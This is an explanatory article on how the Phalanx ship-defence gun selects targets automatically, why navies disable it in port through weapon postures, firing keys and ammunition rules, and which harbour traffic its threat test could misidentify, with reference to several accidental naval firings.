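# Why automatic ship-defence guns are disabled in port

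## How does an automatic ship-defence gun decide to fire?

A close-in weapon system is a short-range gun or missile system that defends one ship against threats that get past its other defences. Most large modern warships carry one. The most widespread is Phalanx, an American 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels and its own radar under a white dome. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an entry on a reference site for naval weapons, lists about 900 of them in 22 navies by February 2007. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires on targets without a person approving the shot. Crews prevent this in harbour, partly because of what the gun measures before it fires.

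Navies wanted automatic ship-defence guns after 21 October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats off Port Said sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with three Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, according to NavWeaps' history of the Phalanx gun, fleets had planned their air defence against piloted aircraft. A cruise missile was smaller and flew lower, and a small country could launch one from a small boat. Phalanx was first proposed in 1968 and entered service in 1980, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

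### How much time there is

An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so the defenders' time depends on how far away it is when the system detects it, locks on and fires. Published figures for these distances disagree. NavWeaps puts first detection at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), the tracking radar's lock at 5 miles and the first shot at about 2 miles. Naval Gazing's *Phalanx* (2021), an essay on a naval history blog, gives 5.5 km, 4.2 km and 1.8 km for the original version. Differences between versions explain some of the gap, and secrecy probably explains some of it too. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page, *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, lists the gun's range only as "Classified".

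The round figures of 8 km for the handover to the tracking radar and 2 km for the first shot are within that spread. The last row of the table uses the National Research Council's judgement that the gun has little effect against targets closer than half a kilometre.

| Point in the engagement | Distance from the ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at Mach 2 (680 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar detects the missile | 18.5 km | 62 s | 27 s |
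| Tracking radar takes over | 8 km | 27 s | 12 s |
| Gun opens fire | 2 km | 6.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Gun loses most of its effect | 0.5 km | 1.7 s | 0.7 s |

Each time is distance divided by speed, so 8,000 m at 300 m/s gives 26.7 seconds. The U.S. Navy training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* gives the time from detecting a cruise missile to engaging it as less than a minute, which fits the top row. A slow missile leaves about 20 seconds between handover and first shot, during which a watch officer would have to notice the contact, rule out a friendly aircraft and give an order. A Mach 2 missile leaves 9 seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, describes the guns as built to respond automatically, faster than a human can react.

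### From detection to the first shot

Two radar antennas sit on the mount above the barrels. The upper one searches for targets and, according to NavWeaps, turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each bearing every two-thirds of a second. An incoming missile flying at 300 m/s comes 200 m closer between sweeps. The gun's computer uses successive echoes to build a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and direction.

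The computer then checks the track against what NavWeaps calls the threat logic. In the published version, the object must be getting closer to the ship, it must be able to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust. The ranges and speeds that satisfy these conditions, together with the directions in which the mount can fire, form the gun's engagement envelope.

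An object can meet the condition about hitting the ship without heading towards it, because the computer also allows for a turn that would bring it in. The program's assumed turning limit is not public, but a rough example shows how much a turn could matter. A missile that flies at 300 m/s and turns at ten times the acceleration of gravity follows a circle with a radius of about 900 m (speed squared over acceleration, or 90,000 divided by 98). If the missile is several kilometres away and on course to pass 500 m from the bow, it can still turn and hit the ship, so a test built on those numbers would count it as a threat.

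The crew influences what the gun will accept mainly by setting its speed limits. In May 1987 an industry source told the Associated Press that a crew could set the system in any mode to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket (*Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, Los Angeles Times). A high minimum speed excludes slow missiles as well as slow aircraft. The settings that ships use are not public.

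None of the three conditions concerns what the object is. Military radars usually determine that with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange by which an aircraft identifies itself. Phalanx does not use IFF. NavWeaps says this and adds that the threat software alone makes the decision to engage; Naval Gazing makes the same point in a footnote. Neither source is official, but the Navy's training text is consistent with them. It describes Phalanx as a stand-alone system that evaluates threats itself, and it lists IFF as an input to the separate Ship Self-Defense System, a network that connects a ship's sensors and weapons. Later versions of Phalanx can work under such a network, in which case, according to FAS, the ship's command system controls the gun's mode and rules of engagement. Judging from how the parts connect, the command system might then stop the gun from firing at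 an aircraft that sends a friendly reply, but this safeguard would not work when the gun runs on its own.

Once an object passes the test, the mount turns to face it and the lower antenna, a tracking radar with a narrower field of view and more precise measurements, takes over. The mount turns at about 115 degrees a second, so it can face the opposite direction in roughly a second and a half. Software and mechanical stops keep the gun from firing into the ship's own structure. Naval Gazing puts the total reaction time to a new target at about 3 seconds, during which a subsonic missile travels 900 m. The computer holds fire until the target is close enough for a good chance of a hit. Then, depending on the mode, it either fires or recommends firing to the operator.

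### Correcting the aim and judging the kill

Most guns of the 1970s fired at a predicted point, and any error in the prediction remained until a person noticed the miss. Phalanx corrects its aim while firing. Its radar tracks both the incoming target and the outgoing bullets, its computer calculates how far from the target the bullets will pass, and its drives move the barrels to bring that distance to zero. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. Naval Gazing cites an estimate that it makes the gun about ten times as lethal. According to NavWeaps, the third bullet is usually on target, though Naval Gazing, in a reply to a reader, called that somewhat optimistic. The National Research Council notes that the gun also scatters its bullets slightly by design, to make up for remaining pointing errors.

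The correction applies only to the aim. The published sequence includes no step in which the computer rechecks its choice of target after firing starts. If the threat test wrongly identifies an object as a threat, the gun therefore fires at it as accurately as it would at a real one.

The gun stops firing when its computer classifies the target as destroyed, which it also does from radar data. The target may vanish from radar because it has exploded or fallen into the sea, or it may suddenly change speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next object on its list, which can hold six. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so the 1,550 rounds in its drum last about 20 seconds. To save ammunition, engineers changed the cease-fire rules in the 1988 version so that the length of a burst would suit the type of target.

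### Fixed rules from the 1970s

All of this automation follows fixed rules. Engineers programmed the threat test in the 1970s, and nobody trained it on examples the way developers train today's image classifiers and language models. The upgrades FAS lists follow the same approach: a search antenna that covers steeper angles, a faster computer with a newer programming language, better calculations against manoeuvring targets, and an infrared camera with a video tracker. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, says that older defensive systems mostly work from fixed "target profiles", which are patterns of sensor readings that count as a target. The three conditions of the Phalanx test are one such profile.

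The program follows fixed rules, so the same track under the same settings should give the same result. Crew who know the rules can therefore work out beforehand which kinds of traffic would satisfy them. But the program cannot take account of facts for which it has no input, such as a flight plan filed with the local airport or a town behind the target.

Official sources differ on how to describe Phalanx. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, notes that British defence doctrine, since withdrawn, called it an "automated" weapon. The U.S. Navy's 2021 *MK 15* fact file uses "autonomously" for the same functions. Despite its old program, Phalanx in automatic mode meets the common definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

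Goalkeeper, which the Dutch firm Signaal (now Thales Nederland) began to develop in 1975, also runs from detection to destruction without help once a crew has switched it on. This seems to contradict the fact file's claim that Phalanx is the only close-in weapon system in service that can do the whole job by itself. Goalkeeper is a seven-barrelled 30 mm gun with a tracking radar and a search radar that handles up to 18 targets. Unlike Phalanx, it has identification friend or foe, so it can rule out aircraft that reply as friendly. It reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from detecting a Mach 2 missile to destroying it, and fires while the missile is between 1,500 m and 300 m from the ship. The missile crosses those 1,200 m in under 2 seconds, which leaves less than 4 seconds for everything before the first shot. The Soviet navy's equivalent, the AK-630, is a six-barrelled 30 mm gun that fires about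 5,000 rounds a minute. Its radar and optical sight are elsewhere on the ship, whereas Phalanx carries its sensors on the mount.

### Automatic, manual and standby

The Navy's training text describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the program selects a target and engages it until it is destroyed. In manual mode, the program does the same up to the decision to shoot, then displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires. Two panels control the gun, one near the mount and one in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship.

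A rough calculation shows how much waiting for an operator shortens the time the gun has to hit a missile. Suppose the recommendation to fire appears when the missile is 2 km away, bullets leave the barrel at 1,100 m/s, and air resistance is ignored. If the gun fires at once on a 300 m/s missile, the first bullets meet it at about 1.6 km, and the gun has about 3.6 seconds of useful hits before the missile is 500 m from the ship. If the operator takes 2 seconds to respond, that falls to 2 seconds. Against a Mach 2 missile, the same delay leaves no time for useful hits, since the first bullets would meet the missile about 400 m from the ship. Manual mode is therefore workable against a slow missile if the operator is alert, but close to useless against a fast one.

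Standby is different from manual. In standby, the gun has power but is not ready to engage; Naval Gazing (2025) describes it as a way of warming the system up. People confused the two after Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark in May 1987. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain said that he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. This puzzled officials who spoke to the Associated Press, since a gun in manual would not have fired but should have sounded alarms. The Navy's investigation, released under freedom of information law (U.S. Navy, 2018), found that the gun had been in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it to manual.

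An operator can also intervene in automatic mode by using an override that makes the gun disengage a target. The override's usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to notice a mistake. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021), who catalogued 28 air defence systems, argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, at speeds that leave no time for deliberation. That seems right for the last seven seconds of a Phalanx engagement, but it is less true of the hours beforehand, when the crew choose the mode and set the speed limits with no missile on the way.

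The current version, Block 1B, adds a case in which a person must decide. It has an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer RTX, says operators can use the control stations to identify a target by eye before engaging it. According to Naval Gazing, the operator fires at boats in bursts of up to 50 rounds and checks the result between bursts. Meanwhile, the search radar keeps scanning for missiles, and the gun can still engage them automatically. So while a crew watches a boat through the camera, the gun may need their approval to fire at the boat but not at an object in the air.

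According to NavWeaps, the gun can engage a target automatically only if the system is on and in automatic mode, the magazine is full and there is ammunition at the gun. If the crew changes any one of these, the gun will not engage automatically, whatever the radar detects.

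## What do navies do to these guns in harbour?

In harbour, crews usually change several of these conditions at once, though the public evidence for this is thin. No navy appears to have published an order giving the Phalanx setting for a ship alongside a pier, and no serving officer seems to have described it in print. The closest documents are a set of American training slides on all of a ship's weapons and a British safety code on ammunition. An American captain's account of automatic firing at sea and the findings on several accidents provide some of the missing detail.

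### What the published rules require

The American slides, from an undated course for naval officers, describe "weapon postures", preset levels of readiness that a commander can order for a whole group of ships. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Posture 3* covers the strictest level, for a ship in its home port. At this level, the captain keeps the firing devices, the removable mechanical or electrical parts that a weapon needs to fire. *Weapon Posture 2* and *Weapon Posture 1* cover the looser levels.

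| Posture | Firing devices | Ammunition | Time to raise readiness | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Out of the weapon, in the captain's custody | Under lock and key | Possibly several hours | Home port and local waters off the continental United States |
| 2 | Out of the weapon, in the custody of authorised crew | In magazines ready for use | Possibly several minutes | Routine steaming on deployment |
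| 1 | In the weapon | Not given | Few operator actions needed to fire | Exercise firings, or on a commander's order |

The scheme includes close-in guns. A note on the Posture 3 slide refers students to page 2-19 of the underlying order for the part on these guns. The order is a tactical note that seems, from its number, to date from 1994. That page would probably show what American crews did to Phalanx in port, but it does not appear to be public. It is also unclear whether the scheme is still in force.

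The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose* says the Navy adopted the postures because of "the Saratoga incident", evidently the night in October 1992 when the American carrier Saratoga accidentally fired two missiles into a Turkish destroyer during an exercise, killing five of its crew. It also reports more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents in the fleet since the postures took effect. It says the postures are meant to prevent accidental firings of any kind and does not single out automatic targeting.

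The British Ministry of Defence's code of practice for military explosives, *DSA 03.OME Part 2 (JSP 482)* (2019), requires a crew to empty the ship's gun bays and ready-to-use ammunition lockers before arriving at a naval base, and to return the contents to the main magazine. The ship can keep its ammunition on board while it is alongside, but the explosives must stay in their proper stowage, and nobody may move or work on them. These restrictions don't apply to explosives the ship needs for its security and for safety at sea. If operations prevent the crew from clearing the guns, the captain must ask the base for a temporary dispensation.

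This chapter of the code makes an exception for close-range weapons, which may have to keep their ammunition "on the mounting and even loaded into the gun" in wartime, or on orders during a deployment at high readiness. The exception would be unnecessary if these weapons normally stayed loaded, so a British Phalanx, which carries its rounds in a drum on the mount, is probably empty in its home base. The chapter does not name Phalanx or give any rule about modes or firing keys.

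No comparable order from a third navy seems to be public. Taiwan's defence ministry has released findings on a missile that one of its ships launched in port. They describe what the crew should have done that day but do not set a general rule for guns.

### Automatic fire is normally off at sea too

Navies also disable these guns at sea, though less strictly than in port. A ship in Posture 2, on a routine deployment, has no firing devices in its weapons, so they could not fire automatically even if a computer selected a target. Dangerous waters were an exception. According to the U.S. Navy's *Battle Group Operations*, air defence in the Fifth Fleet, which covers the Persian Gulf, was at Posture 1, in which a captain may set the fire-control system to track and engage targets automatically.

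According to a note on the same slide, no weapon can fire from any of the three postures until an operator takes a further step. This is hard to reconcile with automatic engagement. Most likely, the computer can select a target and prepare to shoot at Posture 1 while one last control, such as a key, stays in the safe position. For heightened readiness, the instructors recommended a fourth setting, "tactical", which appears in the U.S. Navy's *Ship Systems Configuration*.

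The fullest account from a serving officer is in *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons by Scharre, a former Pentagon official. He interviewed Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre that trains American crews to use Aegis. This combat system links radar, computers and weapons on more than 80 American warships. A captain controls it partly through doctrine statements, which are rules for what Aegis may engage and how much of the process it may carry out by itself.

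A doctrine statement can set one of three levels of automation for a type of target. At the two lower levels, Aegis does part of the preparation for a shot, but a person must act before a missile launches. At the highest level, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the statement's conditions unless someone intervenes. A captain could allow Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give little warning, and require a person's approval for shots at aircraft. If no statement is active, sailors do everything by hand.

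Only the captain may activate these statements, or delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the combat information centre. Galluch told Scharre that a crew never sails with weapons doctrine active unless it expects a fight. On deployments to the Gulf, he was comfortable going months without any active, as long as the statements were tested and ready. He wanted them available because a watch of ten or twelve people can deal with one or two missiles by hand, but might miss one while also fighting small boats and launching a helicopter.

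A ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors draft the statements months before a deployment. When the ship reaches a new region, the crew activates them with the weapons disabled, to find out whether anything in the area would cause the ship to fire in peacetime. The firing inhibit switch, a hardware control with a key, makes this safe. A red light comes on when someone inserts the key. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. While the light is red or the key is out, no firing voltage can reach the weapons, whatever the software commands. The same arrangement would let a crew test its statements against harbour traffic, though Galluch does not mention this being done.

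Galluch's team demonstrated this in a simulator. Working by hand, the sailors went from picking a target to launching a missile in under a minute. In Auto-Special, the missile launched moments after the tactical action officer turned the key to green, and the officer turned it back to red as soon as the missile was away. So the crew controlled when Aegis could fire even in its most automatic setting. The team teaches this procedure and was demonstrating it for a visitor, so crews at sea may be less strict, but the demonstration matches what Galluch said about his own deployments.

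Scharre's account applies less directly to Phalanx. The gun can run on its own, so a ship with no active doctrine statement could still have its Phalanx in automatic mode. Scharre says the firing inhibit switch disables all the ship's weapons, which would include Phalanx on an Aegis ship, but he does not name the gun. Many ships that carry Phalanx, including aircraft carriers, do not have Aegis. The evidence that the gun's automatic fire is normally off at sea comes from the posture scheme and from the captain of the Stark, who said he usually kept his gun in manual mode.

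### From the mode switch to the empty drum

A crew can disable a Phalanx in several ways, each slower to undo than the one before. The quickest is to switch it from automatic to manual or standby at a panel, which takes a moment and stops the computer from firing the gun. The gun stays loaded, its firing circuit still works, and an operator can still fire it in manual mode.

The next control is an override that makes the gun disengage a target. It is similar to the spoken American command "hold fire", which the U.S. Navy training text *Gunnery Officer* defines as an order not to open fire, or to stop if firing has started. The gun can keep tracking and stay pointed at the object while it holds fire. A hold-fire control is most useful when someone is at the panel and watching. No public source reports whether crews leave one engaged when they berth.

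The firing key breaks the circuit, so it also protects against a sailor who presses the wrong button. It gives less protection if it is left in the console, turned to red, because a quarter-turn or so would make the circuit live again. Under Posture 3 the captain holds the firing devices, so a sailor who wants to arm a weapon in port has to go to the captain first.

Cutting the power stops the radar from searching and the mount from turning. Naval fire-control equipment tends to start up in stages. The U.S. Navy lists four power levels for the Mk 86, a system that directs larger guns: pre-standby, standby, operate and radiate. If Phalanx has similar stages, a crew could test much of it without transmitting. It is not documented whether ships in port leave the gun off or in standby, but this probably depends on the length of the stay and the work in progress.

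Removing the ammunition is the most complete measure, because no software error, short circuit or sailor's mistake can fire an empty gun. The documents are also clearest about this measure, since the British code and the American Posture 3 both require crews to put ammunition away.

Going from Posture 3 to a higher level of readiness may take several hours, whereas even a subsonic missile leaves the crew only about a minute to respond. A crew in Posture 3 therefore depends on a warning from somewhere else, hours ahead. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Postures & ROE* states that the postures do not limit a captain's right of self-defence, but that they "may impede ability to defend own ship". The Navy's instructors expected the captain to raise readiness when the threat called for it and to keep superiors informed. According to the U.S. Navy's *Transition Between Weapon Postures*, no superior had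 ever overruled a captain who did so.

### Tracking an airliner without firing

A 2023 video shows that a Phalanx can track an aircraft without firing at it. The video appeared on Twitter on 17 May, according to SlashGear's *Viral Video Shows U.S. Navy Weapon System Targeting A Civilian Plane*. A Phalanx on an American dock landing ship turns to follow what looks like a Boeing 737 overhead while sailors laugh and shout "No!" at the gun, which then lowers its barrels. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* adds that the aircraft might have been a P-8, a Navy patrol plane built on the 737 airframe, though its markings did not look like a P-8's. Neither outlet gives the ship's location.

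The gun's computer may have classed the aircraft as a threat, since the mount normally turns towards an object only after the threat test. The crew may instead have pointed the gun themselves or been running a test. SlashGear suggests that the gun was in a semi-automatic mode in which a person must approve the shot. That is a guess from the footage, because the gun would have looked the same from the deck in automatic mode with the firing key out or the drum empty.

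So the video is poor evidence that a warship nearly shot down an airliner. It does show that a Phalanx can track a large aircraft while people nearby treat this as routine. If only manual mode stopped the gun from firing, the aircraft's safety depended on nobody pressing a button by mistake, and sailors have made that kind of error.

### Why a mode switch is not enough

On the afternoon of 5 May 1994, the Phalanx on the American cruiser Lake Erie fired two rounds while the ship was berthed at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence PNO-II-94-025* (1994) gives the date and time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued it the next day because the rounds contained depleted uranium. The Navy believed they landed in a non-residential area near the town of Aiea, and nobody reported injuries or damage.

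The Navy's investigation took almost a year. *Pearl Harbor gunfire elicits Navy probe* (Kakesako, 2001) summarised the result and dated the accident a day earlier, to 4 May. Sailors had test-fired the gun at sea on 23 March and left two rounds in it. About six weeks later, the same two petty officers did not follow the maintenance procedure, and the gun fired. The Navy demoted both and later reinstated one.

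Neither source gives the mode the gun was in, but it may not have mattered. The mode determines what happens after the computer selects a target, and there is no sign that the computer had selected one, since the crew was working on the gun itself. An override would not have helped, because the gun fires two rounds in under three hundredths of a second. The damage was small because the gun held only two rounds, and the accident would not have happened if someone had made sure the gun was unloaded.

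In a similar accident in Japan in July 2022, the crew of the patrol boat Shimoji were inspecting its 20 mm cannon at anchor when the gun fired towards the port, and live shells hit Irabu island (The Maritime Executive, *Japan Coast Guard Boat Shells Local Island in a Live Fire Incident*, 2022). *Afloat Negligent Discharges*, by the U.S. Navy's Naval Safety Command, reports that a review of three years of near misses on American ships also found accidental firings, both of the ships' larger weapons and of pistols and rifles.

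A firing key can also fail. On 6 September 1982, the Danish frigate Peder Skram accidentally launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile during manoeuvres in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. The missile flew 34 km at low altitude, cut several power lines, hit trees near the village of Lumsås and exploded. The blast destroyed four empty holiday cottages and damaged about 130 other buildings, but hurt nobody.

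The Danish navy concluded that a technical malfunction had caused the launch, because the missile left without anyone activating the launch key. The system had recently had maintenance, and a specialist from the navy's materiel command was checking it at the time. A court convicted the specialist of negligence, but after a second investigation the authorities dropped most of the charges. The missile's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, later paid for the damage. A launch key prevents an accidental launch only if the rest of the wiring works as designed, which is least certain during maintenance. Peder Skram was at sea, but a fault of this kind could occur just as easily at a pier.

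The deadliest of these accidents took place in port. On 1 July 2016, the crew of a Taiwanese corvette docked at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung was rehearsing for an exercise. They were to simulate launching one Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. The ship carried four, two of which had a simulation device that lets a crew go through the whole launch procedure without firing the missile.

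The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the defence ministry found a series of mistakes. The crew should have attached launch connectors, the plugs that carry the order to fire, only to the two missiles with simulation devices. The chief petty officer in charge thought the exercise involved all four missiles, so he asked for four connectors. The ship's weapons officer supplied them and a junior petty officer attached them. The chief then left the operations room. The junior petty officer, now alone, continued through the procedure and pressed the launch button.

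He had sent the order to two missiles, both in combat mode, according to the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016). A simulation device stopped one, but the other, which had no such device, flew out over the Taiwan Strait. It tore through a fishing boat about 40 nautical miles (74 km) away, killing the captain and injuring the three others on board.

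The ministry found that the chief had put the missiles in combat mode himself, but the Kaohsiung District Court found that he had failed to notice they were in it. The Taipei Times reported the court's finding when the court sentenced the three men to between 14 months and two years in prison. On either account, the mode control was in the wrong position and nobody in the room knew it. Two missiles received the same order in the same mode, and the only important difference between them was a piece of hardware on one.

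A former commander of a corvette of the same class claimed that the ship's crew had mishandled a launch key, but the ministry replied that the Hsiung Feng III missile does not have one (*Taipei Times' Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies*, 2016). At the end of August the navy said it would redesign the system to prevent accidental launches.

None of these accidents began with a computer mistaking a harmless object for a threat, and turning off automatic mode would not have prevented any of them. At Zuoying the missile searched for a target automatically and found the fishing boat, but only after a sailor had launched the missile. To avoid similar accidents in port, navies need to lock up firing devices and ammunition whether or not a weapon can select its own targets. Disabling Phalanx in port therefore does not by itself show that navies distrust its targeting.

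### Maintenance, radar, power and people

Crews and contractors repair the gun in port, so some reasons for shutting it down have little to do with accidental fire. A photograph in Parsons (2026), *USS Chosin (CG 65) Sails Into NSWC PHD for Comprehensive Ship Groom*, shows technicians lifting the antenna assembly off the cruiser Chosin's Phalanx for routine maintenance at Port Hueneme, California, in January 2026. Without its antennas, a Phalanx has no radar to search for missiles, although most versions also carry cameras. Even without ammunition, a working mount is dangerous to anyone beside it because it can swing a quarter-turn in less than a second.

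The radar is another reason to disable these guns in port, although no public source shows how much it matters for Phalanx. Strong radar transmissions can harm people close to the antenna, disturb other electronics and, in some conditions, set off electrically fired ammunition. The crew can keep people away from the antenna at sea, but at a pier there may be dockworkers at about the same height on the next ship. Saving electricity is probably a less important reason. Ships in port often shut down their generators and use shore power, so crews have some reason to turn off equipment they don't need.

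Most of the crew also leaves. A duty section stays on board, with a command duty officer in charge when the captain is ashore. Fewer people would then be available to supervise a gun in automatic mode than at sea, and the one person who may activate an Aegis doctrine statement might be ashore. The Ministry of Defence requires a ship to land its explosives before the others leave if too few people will remain on board to follow the explosives rules. It applies this particularly to small warships during leave periods.

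The people who stay aboard guard mainly against intruders and boats. *Ships Complete Force Protection Exercise* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three American ships spent two days in June 2026 on security drills beside the pier at Mayport, Florida, to prepare for visits to foreign ports. At Portsmouth, the main base of Britain's surface fleet, *Keep Clear of Warships Alongside or at Anchor* (King's Harbour Master, 2023) forbids other vessels to come within 50 metres of a berthed warship without permission. A missile would cover that distance in a sixth of a second, so the rule is plainly meant for boats. A ship in this state would have to rely on other ships or on defences ashore to stop a missile.

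## What could the gun mistake for a missile in a harbour?

A Phalanx left loaded and in automatic mode at a pier would apply its threat test to every aircraft its radar picked up. For most harbour traffic, the test's minimum speed matters more than whether the object is approaching or could hit the ship. The real speed limits are not public, so the ones below are invented for illustration.

### An airliner coming in to land

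Suppose a ship lies under the approach to a runway, 5 km short of the touchdown point. An airliner descending on the usual three-degree slope passes about 260 m above the ship (5,000 m × tan 3°) at about 70 m/s.

This airliner meets the first condition because it keeps getting closer to the ship until it is overhead. An airliner that had already passed the ship or was taking off away from it would not meet the condition.

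The second condition depends on how sharply the program assumes an object can turn. If it assumes a turn of one times the acceleration of gravity, a tenth of the figure used earlier for a missile, an object moving at 70 m/s has a turning radius of 500 m (4,900 divided by 9.8). An airliner heading for a point 260 m above the ship could then still curve down into it until it was about 440 m away, measured along the ground. Since the gun has little effect inside 0.5 km, the airliner would meet the second condition for as long as the gun could usefully shoot at it. An airliner on a normal approach would not dive this way, but the computer has no input that identifies the object as an airliner.

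The remaining criterion is speed. The gun would reject the airliner if its minimum target speed were set at 150 m/s, but not if it were set at 50 m/s. The U.S. Navy fact file describes the gun's automatic functions as directed at anti-ship missiles and "high speed aircraft", which suggests that the usual minimum is well above 70 m/s, though the Navy gives no figure. If so, the gun would normally ignore an airliner about to land.

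The margin is smaller for airliners farther from the runway. American rules generally allow aircraft up to 250 knots (129 m/s) below 10,000 feet, so a jet still descending towards the airport may be going nearly twice as fast as one about to touch down. Military jets can fly faster still, and some naval bases are next to an airfield.

A slow object gives people more time to respond. The airliner flies for 86 seconds between the tracking radar's takeover and the first shot, compared with about 20 seconds for a subsonic missile. An operator could use that time to look at the airliner and decline to fire, or to override the gun if it was in automatic mode.

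At least one captain did not rely on the speed limits. The captain of the Stark, who kept his gun in manual to protect friendly aircraft, also wanted to avoid hitting other ships in the crowded Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. His worry about aircraft fits the published threat test, but ships move far too slowly to resemble missiles, so he may have been thinking of ships in the line of fire.

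### Helicopters, light aircraft and drones

The search radar separates moving objects from their surroundings by the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the antenna. Land and sea produce little change, so the radar can filter out their echoes. A hovering helicopter can still pass the filter because its rotor blades are moving fast.

In *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* (1997), Rzemien and Roulette, engineers at the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that advised the Navy on the radar, described the echoes from a helicopter hovering a few kilometres away. Its body produced an echo that looked like sea or land, but its blades produced strong echoes at much higher speeds, which the radar's normal processing would detect. This is useful in war, since a helicopter can attack from a hover. In a harbour, the radar could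 pick up a police or rescue helicopter hovering nearby.

The helicopter should still fail the threat test, because its distance from the ship isn't changing. It might pass if the software treated the speed of the blades as the speed of the aircraft. Rzemien and Roulette describe an extra processing step that could identify a helicopter by matching the fast echoes to a stationary source, but they do not say whether Phalanx includes it. A helicopter flying in to land on a neighbouring ship approaches at perhaps 65 m/s, so whether it passes the test depends on the minimum speed, as with the landing airliner.

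A light aircraft cruises at around 50 m/s, so any minimum speed that excludes the landing airliner excludes it by a wider margin. A hobby drone at 15 m/s is slower still, and its echo may be too weak for the radar to detect until the drone is close. Neither should be a problem when the crew has set the gun for missiles, but both become one when the crew wants it to shoot at drones.

### Boats, cranes and the shore

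A fast launch is slow compared with the missiles the gun is designed to shoot down. In the tests that Rzemien and Roulette describe, a 12 m attack boat reached 20 m/s (39 knots) and a 4 m inflatable reached 8 m/s. The boats ran either straight at the gun or past it on a parallel course, where they produced little or no Doppler shift and were harder to tell from the water. The radar detected the boats well enough, but the engineers warned that the Navy would have to deal with false alarms before adding automatic tracking of surface targets.

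At the time, the gun fired at boats only when an operator started it, so low speed and the operator's judgement both protected a motorboat in the harbour. Navy officials quoted by Warrior Maven, a defence news site, say a newer digital radar has since improved the gun's ability to track targets near the water. They do not mention automatic fire at boats, so both protections probably remain.

Cranes and buildings do not move, so the Doppler filter should remove their echoes, and the threat test would reject any that got through. But early versions of the radar had trouble with land. Measurements showed that land reflected radar at least ten times as strongly as predicted by the model the designers had relied on. Echoes from an island 3.6 km away overloaded the receiver, although the model had predicted that they would not.

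The overload caused false detections indirectly. The radar measures the background noise and sets its detection threshold just above it. When a strong echo overloaded the receiver, the measured noise dropped, and the threshold dropped with it. Once the echo had passed, the noise returned to normal faster than the threshold did, so for a moment the radar registered ordinary noise as objects. Rzemien and Roulette report that in tests at sea this produced many false alarms near large land masses. Engineers then adjusted the receiver to keep the noise level steady and replaced the model.

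These were false detections, not shots. The gun would fire only if false echoes lined up over several sweeps into a track approaching the ship at a missile's speed, and the tracking radar then locked on to something. Random noise is unlikely to do that. NavWeaps also reports that in 1977 trials the gun picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands, despite heavy jamming.

Still, this radar is poorly suited to use at a pier. The engineers gave no predictions for land closer than 3.6 km because the system's performance there was undefined, and a berthed ship has land within a few metres. Large flat surfaces can also create false targets by reflecting radar signals. Air traffic radars sometimes show a "ghost" aircraft when a building reflects the echo of a real one. A Doppler filter would not remove the ghost, because it moves. It is not known whether Phalanx has ever tracked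 one.

Other radars can also cause false detections. On a ship in the Arabian Gulf, these rose sharply when both of its Phalanx mounts were transmitting, because pulses from one reached the other at regular intervals and looked like echoes from a moving object. The engineers fixed this by changing the timing of the pulses. Several ships moored together might interfere with one another in the same way, but Rzemien and Roulette studied only two mounts on one ship. Their work is also nearly thirty years old and concerns an earlier radar, so the faults they found may no longer exist.

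### What happens when a crew lowers the speed limit

A crew worried about drones could lower the gun's minimum target speed. The table uses three invented limits and rough typical speeds to show which objects would then meet the speed condition.

| Object | Speed | Minimum 150 m/s | Minimum 40 m/s | Minimum 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
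| Airliner farther from the runway | Up to 129 m/s | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Airliner about to land | 70 m/s | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Helicopter in transit | 65 m/s | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Light aircraft | 50 m/s | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Fast launch | 20 m/s | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
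| Hobby drone | 15 m/s | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Crane or building | 0 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

A minimum speed of 40 m/s would let the gun engage an attack drone, but also nearly every powered aircraft approaching the ship. No speed limit can separate the drone from the light aircraft, since they fly at about the same speed. The crew could also lower the maximum so that the gun accepts only objects between 40 and 60 m/s, but this would exclude missiles as well as the landing airliner.

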